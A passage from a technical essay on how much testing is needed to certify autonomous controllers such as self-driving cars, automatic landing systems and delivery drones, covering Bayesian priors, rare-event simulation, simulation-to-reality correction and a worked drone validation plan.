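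The 271 million miles also span several years of software development. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires counting only miles driven by the current software. Under that rule, the total doesn't give a failure rate for the version now on the road. It is better evidence that the company can keep changing its software while maintaining its safety record.

Waymo calls these data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness through its safety case. Waymo had to deploy driverless cars on public roads to collect the data, so the data could not have justified the decision to deploy them.

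### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian prior can include what a developer knows before testing starts, but few people can say how plausible they find every possible failure probability. Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method uses whichever prior fits that belief and gives the least confidence in the claim.

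*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Suppose the claim to be tested is a failure limit of 1%, with 95% confidence. The worst prior puts the 80% exactly at 10⁻³, the highest value the belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1%, where the controller breaks the limit but is as hard as possible to catch. After n safe rollouts, the probability that the controller meets the limit is

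θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)ⁿ]

where θ is the initial confidence, 0.8, and ε is the failure probability it refers to, 0.001. This reaches 95% after 173 safe rollouts, compared with 299 for the ordinary zero-failure test.

In the next table, only the initial confidence changes. The last column applies the same calculation to the human death rate from Kalra and Paddock. In both cases, the initial confidence is in the belief that the true rate is at most a tenth of the limit.

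| Initial confidence | Safe rollouts for a 1% limit | Miles without a death to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 569 | 524 million |
| 50% | 326 | 300 million |
| 80% | 173 | 159 million |
| 90% | 83 | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Raising the initial confidence from 50% to 90% removes three-quarters of the testing, and at 95% no testing is needed. The amount of testing depends just as much on how far below the limit the assessor believes the rate to be. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars' death rate is at least 20% below the human rate needs 343 million miles, which is more than the ordinary test takes. If the assessor believes only that the controller meets the limit, no number of safe rollouts can raise that confidence, because the worst prior places all the good controllers exactly at the limit and all the bad ones just above it, where safe rollouts can't distinguish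 them.

A single failure can also reduce confidence in the claim to zero. The belief that the failure rate is below 10⁻³ allows for a controller that never fails. After a failure, the worst prior puts the whole 80% on such a controller, which the failure has ruled out. The assessor can prevent this by also stating a minimum failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* supports such a minimum for driverless vehicles, on the grounds that nobody can expect their software to be free of faults. With a minimum of one in 10,000, the 1% claim takes 621 rollouts if one of them fails, compared with 173 if none does.

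### Where the initial belief comes from

One objection is that the initial belief needs evidence of its own. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already put that chance at 45.8%. The test raises it only to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the initial belief.

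A good record with earlier products could support the belief, but only slowly. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%. For the 1% claim, a success means an earlier controller that fails less than once in a thousand rollouts, and showing this for just one controller takes 2,995 safe rollouts. The 90% belief saves only 216 rollouts. Collecting such a record just to shorten one test is therefore not worthwhile, but a company that already has one can use it.

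Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, reply that ignoring prior knowledge is wasteful when a vehicle's design gives strong reasons to expect safety. Their method is meant to use such knowledge without the optimism that a convenient prior can introduce. It also makes the disagreement more specific, because a regulator who doubts the result can ask why the developer is 90% confident and not 50%, and can see that the difference changes the required testing by 224 million miles. This is an advantage over informal judgement, but the method can't supply the missing evidence. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the rate is ten times lower still needs about 830 million failure-free hours.

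### Staged deployment

If the evidence can't be collected before deployment, a developer can start with a small deployment and expand it as evidence accumulates. Kalra and Paddock suggest that pilot studies may be an essential step before widespread use. They also recommend regulations designed from the start for this gradual expansion, with scheduled reviews and safety requirements that change as regulators learn more.

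A company might start with 50 cars in one district, then add cars when the upper bound on serious crashes falls below a preset level. Expanding in stages doesn't make a fatal crash less likely over the whole programme. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet with 1 million miles and no deaths has a 1 in 275 chance of reaching 275 million miles without one. An observer with good reasons to trust the cars would give much better odds, but neither estimate depends on the number of stages.

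Deploying the cars in stages reduces the harm done before anyone notices a problem. Suppose the cars are ten times as deadly as human drivers and cause a death every 9 million miles on average. If regulators need two months after the first death to investigate and stop the service, a fleet that drives 1 million miles a month will probably cause no more deaths in that time, while one that drives 17 million miles a month will cause three or four more.

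Each expansion can also bring new conditions. Waymo's results in Phoenix would have been a poor guide to its results in San Francisco, so a company entering a new city has reason to start small there too. The first miles in each place mainly show whether minor crashes are more common than expected, because serious ones are too rare to appear.

For aircraft, even staged deployment gathers evidence too slowly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to accumulate 3 billion hours, and the aircraft would be retired long before then.

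The early stages are ethically difficult because the people exposed bear a risk that nobody has measured, while most of the benefit goes to those who come later. Passengers can decline to ride, but pedestrians and other drivers can't avoid the cars as easily, and nobody asks for their individual consent.

Delay also harms people if the cars turn out to be safer. Waymo estimated that its fleet, then driving over 4 million miles a week, prevented about one crash with a serious injury every eight days. At that rate, keeping the fleet off the road for a year would have meant about 46 more such crashes. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, ask whether to accept smaller risks in the short term for larger gains later, and how policy can encourage rapid learning.

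This argument is stronger in hindsight than at the time of the decision. Waymo's estimate comes from cars already in service, and before they had driven millions of miles, nobody could know whether a delay would lead to more deaths or fewer. A company with an unsafe car could have made the same argument for an early launch. The argument is stronger when test drives with a human ready to take over have already shown a low rate of ordinary crashes, and when the first stage of the launch is small enough that few people would be harmed if the company were wrong.

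Kalra and Paddock propose that developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability during pilot studies. This can help compensate injured people, but it doesn't determine who may accept the risk on behalf of everyone else on the street. In practice public authorities decide, and some of the largest American cities are still reluctant to allow Waymo. Infobae reports that their officials cite traffic disruption and the possible loss of driving jobs.

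## Using simulation, rare-event sampling and proof to reduce the number of rollouts

Automatic landing systems operate under limits of about one dangerous touchdown in a million landings, but no manufacturer makes a million test landings. They simulate most of the landings and check the simulation with a short flight-test programme. Other methods also reduce the number of simulated rollouts. All of them rely on an assumption that the missing rollouts would have tested, so a developer using one has to know what it assumes.

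### Certified automatic landing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's specification *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) lists the touchdown errors that matter and gives acceptable probabilities for each. The applicant has to account for variations in the aircraft's weight, balance and flap settings, the wind and turbulence, the guidance signal from the ground, and the tolerances of the equipment.

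| Event | Probability when all conditions vary | Probability with one condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far down the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centre line | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load on the aircraft above its structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

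The last column prevents good results in ordinary conditions from hiding poor ones in, say, the heaviest permitted aircraft.

Applicants can calculate exceedance probabilities by simulation and use flight tests to validate the simulation. EASA notes that programmes of 100 landings have typically been used for this validation. If those landings were treated as pass/fail rollouts, 100 without an exceedance would show at 95% confidence only that the probability is below 3%, 30,000 times the usual limit of 10⁻⁶. Showing 10⁻⁶ that way would take about 3 million landings without an exceedance.

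But the flight tests are meant to check the simulator. Engineers can compare its predictions with measurements from every landing, such as the touchdown point, sink rate and bank angle. If touchdown points vary with a standard deviation of 80 m, 100 landings are enough to estimate their average to within about 16 m and the standard deviation to within about 14%. Engineers would almost certainly notice if the simulator predicted touchdowns 40 m too early. Jiang and Yang also stopped at 100 landings, but they used them to estimate a failure rate directly, which takes far more data than checking an average.

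The 100 landings don't directly test the rare events. If such an event has a probability of exactly 10⁻⁶ per landing, the chance of seeing one in 100 landings is 1 in 10,000. The claim about those events therefore depends on the simulator staying accurate in conditions more extreme than the test pilots met, and EASA limits how far an applicant can extrapolate. The flight tests should reach the full steady wind used in the simulation. If they can't, EASA may accept at least four landings at 80% of that wind or more, provided the system showed satisfactory margins and the simulation matched the flights. For high airfields, simulation backed by 10 to 15 landings at 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000 feet. EASA gives no credit for simulation at 11,000 feet and above.

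The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which is guidance, not law, sets the same limits of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ for normal conditions. Applicants can demonstrate performance by flight tests, or by analysis and simulator tests supported by flight tests. For satellite-based landing guidance, the limits rise to 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ when an undetected satellite fault distorts the signal. The calculation must assume the fault is present, so applicants can't argue that such faults are rare.

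The FAA also uses about 100 approaches to check that at least 95% end in a landing rather than being broken off by the pilot. Five broken-off approaches in 100 would meet this guideline, although at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 10%. This uncertainty is tolerable because breaking off an approach is safe.

For landings in which the pilot follows guidance on a head-up display, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, with pilots of varying experience. A run of 1,000 simulated landings without an exceedance bounds the probability of one at only 0.3%. To lower that bound to 10⁻⁶, the applicant has to simulate millions of landings or find a method that needs fewer.

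### Importance sampling

A developer who knows which conditions are dangerous can simulate them more often than they occur, then correct for the excess. If a condition θ has probability μ(θ) in operation and q(θ) in the test, each rollout gets the weight

w(θ) = μ(θ) / q(θ)

and the estimated failure probability from N rollouts is

p̂ = (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w_N F_N) / N

where F is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a safe one.

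Suppose strong gusts occur in 1% of landings, and the developer simulates them in half of 1,000 rollouts. A gusty rollout has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a calm one 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 20 gusty landings fail and no calm ones do, the estimate is 20 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.04%. If that estimate is right, plain sampling would need about 50,000 landings to find 20 failures.

However, the estimate is much less reliable than the 20 failures suggest. A single failure in calm air would raise it sixfold, because it would count as much as 99 failures in gusts. The 500 calm landings without a failure show only that calm landings fail less than 0.6% of the time. Unless the developer has other reasons to believe that calm landings are safe, the upper bound on the overall failure probability is therefore also about 0.6%, twice the 0.3% that a plain test of 1,000 landings with no failures would give.

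However the developer chooses test conditions, testing some more often than they occur means testing others less often. For any failure limit p*, there is some set of conditions with total probability p* that the test samples no more often than plain sampling would. A controller that fails only in those conditions is at least as likely to pass a zero-failure test as it would be with plain sampling. Importance sampling can therefore reduce the number of rollouts below the number required for a plain zero-failure test only if the developer knows something about where the failures are.

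Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, protect against a wrong guess by mixing the two kinds of sampling. They draw a share α of the rollouts from the region where they expect failures and the rest from the operating distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), so one unexpected failure can't dominate the result. They also derive an upper bound that holds for any number of rollouts. The exact binomial bound no longer applies, because weighted failures don't count as whole numbers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most

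p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(1 − α)(N − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted results.

At 95% confidence, the last term alone is at least 8.6/N, compared with 3/N for the plain zero-failure test. The bound therefore suits long tests of controllers that occasionally fail, not short tests with no failures. In a simulated quadrotor with a true failure probability of about 1.37%, a million rollouts gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. That gain would matter only if a developer's limit lay between the two bounds. The gain was clearer for a cruise controller, where the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank almost in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. Dietrich and colleagues learned the quadrotor's failure region from earlier simulations, and the learned region missed some of the failures.

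*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* points out that rare-event methods usually report a single estimate or an approximate interval. Neither is enough for certification, which needs an upper bound with a known error rate. If the developer stops sampling when the estimate appears to settle, the bound must also be anytime-valid.

The rare event can also come from the controller itself, because some learned policies choose actions at random, with probabilities the network calculates, and may occasionally produce a dangerous sequence. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a copy of the network until the dangerous sequence becomes common, then use importance weights to estimate its probability under the original. They tested this on networks with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹,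 whose probabilities they had estimated independently. The method covers only the policy's random choices, so a developer would still need to sample weather, traffic and other outside conditions separately.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If a dangerous bank angle at touchdown is 5°, a landing that reaches it must first pass all the smaller angles. Writing F₁, F₂, …, F_m for increasingly severe events, with F_m as the failure itself, the probability of failure is

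P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1})

The developer simulates 500 landings, keeps the 50 with the largest bank angles, and varies their wind and gusts slightly to produce new landings that are at least as bad. The worst tenth of these form the next level. After six levels, the probability of a landing that bad is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016), in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*, applied this to a landing system for small aircraft, with 500 samples per level. They estimated a one-in-a-million probability that the bank angle would exceed 3.6°, and the same probability that the crab angle, the difference between the aircraft's heading and the runway's direction at touchdown, would exceed 2.5°. The limit for both angles was 5°.

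The reported standard deviation of the estimate is about 35% of a probability of 10⁻⁶. Plain simulation would need about 8 million landings for the same precision, while six levels of 500 need only 3,000. The 35% may be optimistic because it is only slightly above the 33% that fully independent samples at every level would give, and these samples are related, since each is a variation on an earlier one.

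The result also covers only the conditions in the model. Mumm and colleagues limited the average wind to 5 knots, whereas EASA's simulations for high airfields typically include headwinds of at least 25 knots. They varied the wind, gusts, altimeter offset and lift near the ground, but left most sensor errors and errors in the aerodynamic data for later work. More samples would have made the estimate more precise but would not have extended it to stronger winds.

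### Missing a failure mode

Subset simulation finds failures by following a measurement that gets steadily worse, so it can miss a failure that happens without warning. Suppose gusts cause a dangerous bank angle in one of every million landings, while jumps in the altimeter reading do so in one of every 100,000, with no unusual bank angle beforehand. The first 500 landings have a 0.5% chance of including such a jump. If none occurs, the later levels concentrate on gusts, and the developer reports a probability of one in a million when the true probability is 11 times that.

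Importance sampling has the same weakness when it learns where to sample. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a common method that moves the test distribution towards the failures in successive rounds, and notes that its estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mixture of test distributions to cover several regions at once. The mixture accurately estimated probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ with relatively few samples in the paper's numerical examples. Researchers can tell when a method has missed a region in such examples because the answers are known, but a developer with a new controller has no known answer to check against.

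Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, show that a directed search can be efficient but its results can be narrow. They simulated another vehicle cutting in front of a commercial self-driving truck while errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 episodes. In the same test, a simple driving model of the kind common in academic studies collided in 40% of episodes, so methods that work on such models might well have failed on the truck.

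The researchers then trained two search programs for 1,000 episodes each and ran them for another 300. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find likely errors that cause a collision, produced collisions in 94.6% of episodes. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which learns to generate increasingly dangerous errors, produced them in 3.1%. But adaptive stress testing had converged on a single pattern of error, while the collisions found by diffusion-based sampling were more varied and more likely to occur.

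Neither percentage is a failure rate for the truck, because both programs deliberately chose harmful errors and the researchers didn't weight the results to correct for this. The evidence for the failure rate under the assumed sensor errors is still the 2,000 plain episodes, which give an upper bound of 0.15%. The searches are more useful for finding what to fix. In five of the second program's nine collisions, the truck could still have braked in time, so Warner and colleagues attribute those to the planning software. The other four were physically unavoidable.

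### Fitting the tail of a measured margin

A pass/fail score treats a touchdown 1 m inside the limit the same as one in the middle of the zone. Recording the distance from the limit makes each rollout more informative, because the developer can fit a curve to the measurements and extend it to the limit. Near misses also give an early sign of trouble. The 300 episodes from the truck study's second search program included ten near misses as well as the nine collisions.

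EASA uses a simple form of this idea to calculate landing distance. It takes the average touchdown point plus three standard deviations, then adds 15%. If touchdown points follow a normal distribution, about one landing in 740 touches down more than three standard deviations past the average.

Extending the curve to one in a million is much riskier. Suppose a landing system touches down 443 m past the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 80 m. The 823 m limit is then 4.75 standard deviations away, and under a normal distribution the chance of exceeding it is one in a million. A logistic distribution with the same average and standard deviation has a similar bell shape but slightly heavier tails, and under it the chance is 1 in 5,500.

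A hundred landings aren't enough to tell these curves apart reliably. The chance that none of the landings goes more than three standard deviations past the average is 87% with the normal curve and 65% with the logistic one. Even if the curve is normal, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 14% larger than the estimate from 100 landings, which would raise the probability to 1 in 65,000.

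Extreme-value theory avoids choosing a curve for all the data by fitting only the largest values. Above a high threshold u, the tails of many distributions come close to the form

P(X > x) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/β).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 simulated landings have a sink rate above 5 feet per second, β is 0.5, and the limit is 10 feet per second.

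| Shape ξ | Probability of exceeding 10 feet per second |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 102,000 |

With 100 values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data are compatible with every row. The developer could reduce that error to 0.01 with a million simulated landings, but with that many landings, simply counting failures would also be informative.

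Using the fitted curve also means assuming that extreme results have the same causes as moderately bad ones. Touchdown speeds recorded with all sensors working are no evidence about landings in which a sensor fails. Tail fitting is therefore most convincing when the limit is only slightly beyond the recorded values, or when the margin is so large that any plausible curve leads to the same conclusion.

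### Proving part of the conditions safe

Proof can justify what importance sampling has to assume, namely that some conditions contain no failures. If a developer proves that the controller is safe in all conditions except a set R, and R has probability w in operation, then

p = w × p_R

where p_R is the failure probability inside R. To keep p within p*, the developer only has to show that p_R is at most p*/w. At 95% confidence, this takes about

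n = 3w / p*

safe rollouts, all with conditions drawn from R. If w is no larger than p*, it takes none.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* applies this calculation to a limit of 10⁻⁹, which requires about 3 billion runs if sampling is used alone. The table also includes a limit of one in a thousand.

| Share of conditions not proved safe | Runs for a limit of 10⁻⁹ | Runs for a limit of 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
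| All | 3 billion | 2,995 |
| 10% | 300 million | 299 |
| 1% | 30 million | 29 |
| 0.1% | 3 million | 0 |
| 0.0001% | 3,000 | 0 |

In a simulator, the tester can easily start every run inside R, but with a real aircraft, they might have to wait for weather that occurs once in a million landings.

The paper's tool, DiSE, alternates between proof and sampling, choosing whichever is expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most for the computation it requires. One test was to determine whether the rate of a rare event was above or below thresholds very close to the true rate. DiSE needed about 520 runs, while plain sampling gave no answer within 200,000 runs for the closest thresholds.

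The advantage was less consistent on 126 programs from a standard test collection. DiSE calculated the exact rate for 59 of them, but its median uncertainty was larger than that of plain sampling, which gave the tighter result on 62. The 126 programs were left from 601 after the researchers removed those that the tool couldn't handle, that had no variable input, or that ran too long or crashed.

Learned controllers are much harder to prove safe than the deterministic programs with whole-number inputs that DiSE handles. A neural network takes continuous measurements, and the proof has to follow its effect on a moving machine over many steps. In the CartPole study, a verifier could not prove any of six good policies safe for 200 steps. A verifier that fails on the full range of starting states may still succeed on part of it, but proving 90% of conditions safe reduces the number of rollouts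 only tenfold. That would help a lot with a limit of one in a thousand, but a limit of 10⁻⁹ would still require far too many rollouts.

The calculation also requires an accurate w. If a developer believes that the unproved conditions occur once in a million landings and runs 3,000 safe rollouts in those conditions, the claimed failure probability is 10⁻⁹ per landing. If the conditions actually occur once in 100,000 landings, the same rollouts support only 10⁻⁸. The paper assumes that the operating distribution is known exactly and leaves uncertainty about it to future work. For a physical machine, the proof also depends on the equations that describe its motion. A worn brake or an icy wing that the equations omit could cause failures in conditions that the developer has proved safe.

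### Combining simulated and physical rollouts

All these methods estimate how often the controller fails in the simulator. To learn about real performance, the developer has to compare the two. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents a method called SureSim, which runs a small number of rollouts both physically and in simulation, from matching starting conditions. The average difference within these pairs corrects a much larger set of simulated rollouts. In its simplest form, the estimate is

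average of the extra simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 60 physical rollouts and in 90% of the matching simulations. If it succeeds in 86% of 2,000 further simulations, SureSim subtracts the 10-percentage-point difference and estimates a physical success rate of 76%. Its confidence interval accounts for sampling error in both the 86% and the 10-point correction.

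The SureSim experiments used a robot arm to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and scored partial as well as complete successes. Each object's 3D model was built from a single photograph. With 60 pairs of real and simulated scores, the correlation for one policy was 0.72, and SureSim reduced the number of physical trials needed for an equally narrow interval by just over 25%. For another policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%.

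For the second policy, the interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 extra simulations, and even 50,000 could not bring it below a minimum width. This is because extra simulations reduce only the uncertainty about the simulator's average score, not the uncertainty about the gap between simulation and reality, which depends on the 60 pairs.

For the same policy, the correlation of 0.59 came from tests with four starting positions, one of which was hard both in simulation and in reality. Without that position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and SureSim did no better than physical trials alone. The simulator showed which position was hard but didn't predict which objects would be difficult in the other three.

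If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, their difference has a variance of 2(1 − ρ)σ². This is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above one half, so a simulator with a lower correlation makes the correction noisier than the real scores.

In principle, even a weak correlation can help a little if the developer multiplies the simulated scores by a suitable factor. But the developer must estimate that factor from the same few pairs. In tests that used a second simulator in place of reality, an older method of this kind gave intervals that missed the true average more often as the number of simulations grew.

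SureSim's guarantee holds even with a poor simulator, although the interval is then wider. This is its main advantage over trusting the simulated success rate. The guarantee does require the paired and extra set-ups to come from the same distribution. The SureSim experiments could only approximate this, because the extra objects came from an online collection of 3D models. Building and calibrating the simulator may also take more effort than running the 15 or 20 physical trials it saves, unless a laboratory can reuse it for many policies.

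*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng, 2026) also uses simulation to supplement a few costly physical runs of a fixed controller. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines that approach with anytime-valid bounds, which make it easier to stop the physical trials early.

### Rare failures that the simulator misses

These methods estimate average performance, and they help much less with a strict failure limit. A real failure either also occurs in the matching simulation or it doesn't, so

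real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + d

where d is the probability that a rollout fails in reality but succeeds in simulation. Only paired rollouts can measure d. If 60 pairs include no such case, d could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. A billion safe simulations would then support a claim that the controller fails less than about 5% of the time in reality. To show a limit of one in a thousand this way, the developer needs about 3,000 physical rollouts, the same number as without a simulator.

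Automatic landing certification avoids this by comparing measurements instead of counting disagreements. If the simulator predicts touchdown points, sink rates and flight paths correctly in 100 landings, engineers infer that it will stay accurate in slightly stronger winds, because they understand the physics and expect small changes in the wind to have small effects.

Simulation gives weaker evidence of safety when a learned controller works from camera images. The controller's response can change abruptly with lighting or texture, and a simulator that reproduces the robot's motion accurately may still get those details wrong. A developer can strengthen the evidence by comparing the controller's outputs on real and simulated images, and by physically repeating simulated near misses where that is safe. These repeats show whether the near misses also happen on the real robot, but they can't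 reveal failures that the simulator never produced.

Developers increasingly use learned video models as simulators because they are quicker to set up than physics-based ones. *Physical AI* warns that errors can come from both the predicted video and the program that judges whether the robot succeeded. It describes a learned simulator that its developers validated by comparing average scores for four policies. Agreement between averages doesn't show that the simulator can predict individual rollouts or assess a different type of policy. Retraining the controller can also lead it into situations the earlier comparison didn't cover, so the developer may need new physical pairs even if the simulator hasn't changed.

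## A validation plan worked from claim to verdict

An invented company wants to fly medicines by drone from a warehouse to 20 clinics. A learned controller lands the drone, taking control 30 metres above each pad. The company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that at most one landing in 1,000 on these pads fails in daylight, without rain and in winds up to 8 metres per second. Its engineers expect a true failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, based on simulations. At 100 landings a day, the claimed limit would mean one failure every ten days on average, and the expected rate would mean one every 100 days.

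A landing fails if the drone touches down off the pad, hits the ground faster than 1 metre per second, tips over, collides with something or cuts its motors in the air. Any one of these is enough, as in Jiang and Yang's study. The company also has to decide in advance how to score less obvious cases, such as an emergency landing in an empty field. The FAA addressed this question in its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Amazon's MK27-2 delivery drone. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, argued that a precautionary landing in a safe place should not invalidate a test, but the FAA counts any emergency landing outside the designated area as a failure. The invented company does the same, and also counts it as a failure if a remote pilot takes over during a landing.

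### Two plans, and two candidates

The shortest plan requires 2,995 landings with no failures. Allowing one failure raises the number to 4,742. The table also gives the numbers for two release candidates, with the 5% error split equally between them.

| Candidates tested | Landings for each | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
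| One | 2,995 | 0 | 74% | 55% |
| One | 4,742 | 1 | 92% | 75% |
| Two | 3,688 | 0 | 69% | 48% |
| Two | 5,570 | 1 | 89% | 69% |

For a single candidate, the longer plan takes 1,747 more landings and cuts the chance of rejecting a good controller from 26% to 8%. The company commits to the longer plan before testing starts.

Some regulators would not accept a plan that allows a failure. When someone asked the FAA what percentage of failures was acceptable in the MK27-2's tests, it answered that none was. The company's two plans are equally unlikely to approve a controller whose failure rate is at the limit, although a clean record looks more reassuring.

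The company has two candidates, one of which descends more slowly. Testing both would take 11,140 landings, so the company chooses one first. Counting failures in a short trial would hardly help, since even a controller at the maximum allowed failure rate has a 74% chance of completing 300 landings without a failure. Measuring how close each run came to breaking a stated rule is more informative. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, calculate this from sensor logs. The company applies the method to touchdown speed in simulation, finds that the slower candidate stays further below the speed limit, and physically tests only that one.

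### What to do with 300 landings

Before the service starts, every test landing needs a field crew, and the company can afford only 300. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.99%, or about 1 in 100. A controller that fails once in 200 landings, five times the limit, would still have a 22% chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

Weakening the claim to 1 in 100 would allow an average of one failure a day at 100 landings a day, which is too many next to a clinic entrance. Keeping the limit of 1 in 1,000 with only 300 clean landings would mean lowering the confidence level to 26%.

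Narrower operating conditions don't change this arithmetic. Three hundred landings on calm days support a limit of about 1 in 100 for calm days. But a restriction can exclude conditions that the test barely covered, or it can make a looser limit acceptable by making a failure less harmful. The FAA requires fewer test hours for a drone flying over farmland than for the same drone delivering parcels in a city. It had planned to base testing on population density, but concluded that density is a poor guide to how many people are under a flight path. An industrial area may have few residents but be crowded during working hours.

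A restriction also has to work in practice. If the MK27-2 isn't approved for rain, snow or ice, the FAA's criteria require a ban on knowingly flying into them. Amazon must also either set limits that prevent the drone from accidentally entering such weather, or show that the drone can detect it and avoid or leave it.

Simulation could supply thousands more landings overnight, but if the company checks only whether 300 physical landings and their matching simulations end the same way, it can still support a limit of only about 1 in 100. To support a stricter limit, its engineers would need to compare measurements such as touchdown speed, as in automatic landing certification. Until they have done that, the company should report simulated and physical results separately.

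If none of these options is acceptable, the company should not deploy the drone, and vans can continue to deliver the medicines.

The company chooses to restrict the operation by fencing off 30 metres around every pad. If a landing fails, it should lose only a drone and a parcel, so it accepts a limit of 1 in 100 for that service. After 300 clean landings, it starts deliveries behind the fences. Those deliveries serve as the 4,742-landing test, which takes 48 days and determines whether the company can remove the fences. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for automated vehicles, called confidence bootstrapping, in which the operator limits the risk early on and safe operation gradually supports stronger predictions.

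### The preset decisions

The company signs and dates this list before the first fenced delivery:

1. The test covers version 1 of the controller, including the sensors and software that supply its inputs.
2. An engineer who did not train the controller scores each landing, using the written definition of failure.
3. Clinic orders determine the pad and the time, and a random draw determines which drone flies.
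4. Every landing counts if the wind is within the limit when the descent begins. The company reports the others separately.
5. The company approves the controller after 4,742 landings if at most one has failed. A second failure ends the test without approval.
6. Engineers may investigate a failure but may not change the controller during the test. Anyone may stop the flights for safety reasons.
7. Any change to the controller or its inputs creates a new version, and its count starts at zero. The 5% error applies to each version separately.
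8. If the controller isn't approved, the fences stay up and the company may not repeat the test on the same version.

The fourth decision uses the wind at the start of the descent because someone who has just seen a crash might be tempted to look for a gust to justify excluding it.

### One failure

On landing 1,860, the drone hits a pad at 1.4 metres per second and bends a leg. The log shows a gust off the clinic roof. The wind was 7 metres per second when the descent began, so the landing counts as a failure.

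The test would be over under the zero-failure plan, but under this one the controller can still pass if the remaining 2,882 landings are all safe. The chance of that is 75% for a controller that fails once in 10,000 landings and 5.6% for one exactly at the limit.

The engineers think they can fix the gust problem with a small change. They may make the change, but the repaired controller would be version 2 and would need 4,742 new landings. The Small UAV Coalition objected to this kind of rule in its comments on the MK27-2 criteria. It wanted applicants to be able to keep the flights already counted if they found the cause of a failure and showed that a repair prevents it. The FAA kept its requirement for testing without such failures.

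The company leaves version 1 unchanged, since the fences protect people from a repeat. No other landing fails, so version 1 passes with one failure in 4,742 landings. The upper bound on its failure rate is just under 1 in 1,000.

Without the fences, people, wheelchairs and parked cars will be near the pads, and a controller that uses a camera may react to them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a method for reusing evidence about automated vehicles in a new setting. The assessor states how confident they are that the vehicle will be no less safe there, and the method calculates a cautious result from that belief and the earlier record, which helps only up to a point. The drone company has no evidence yet for such a belief, so it first stages landings with people and vehicles just outside the fences and checks whether the controller's movements change. It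 then opens two pads before the other 18.

### One software update

Three months later, the supplier of the altitude sensor releases an update that filters out dust. The neural network is unchanged, so a manager suggests that the approval still applies. The approval no longer applies under the seventh preset decision, because the network's inputs have changed.

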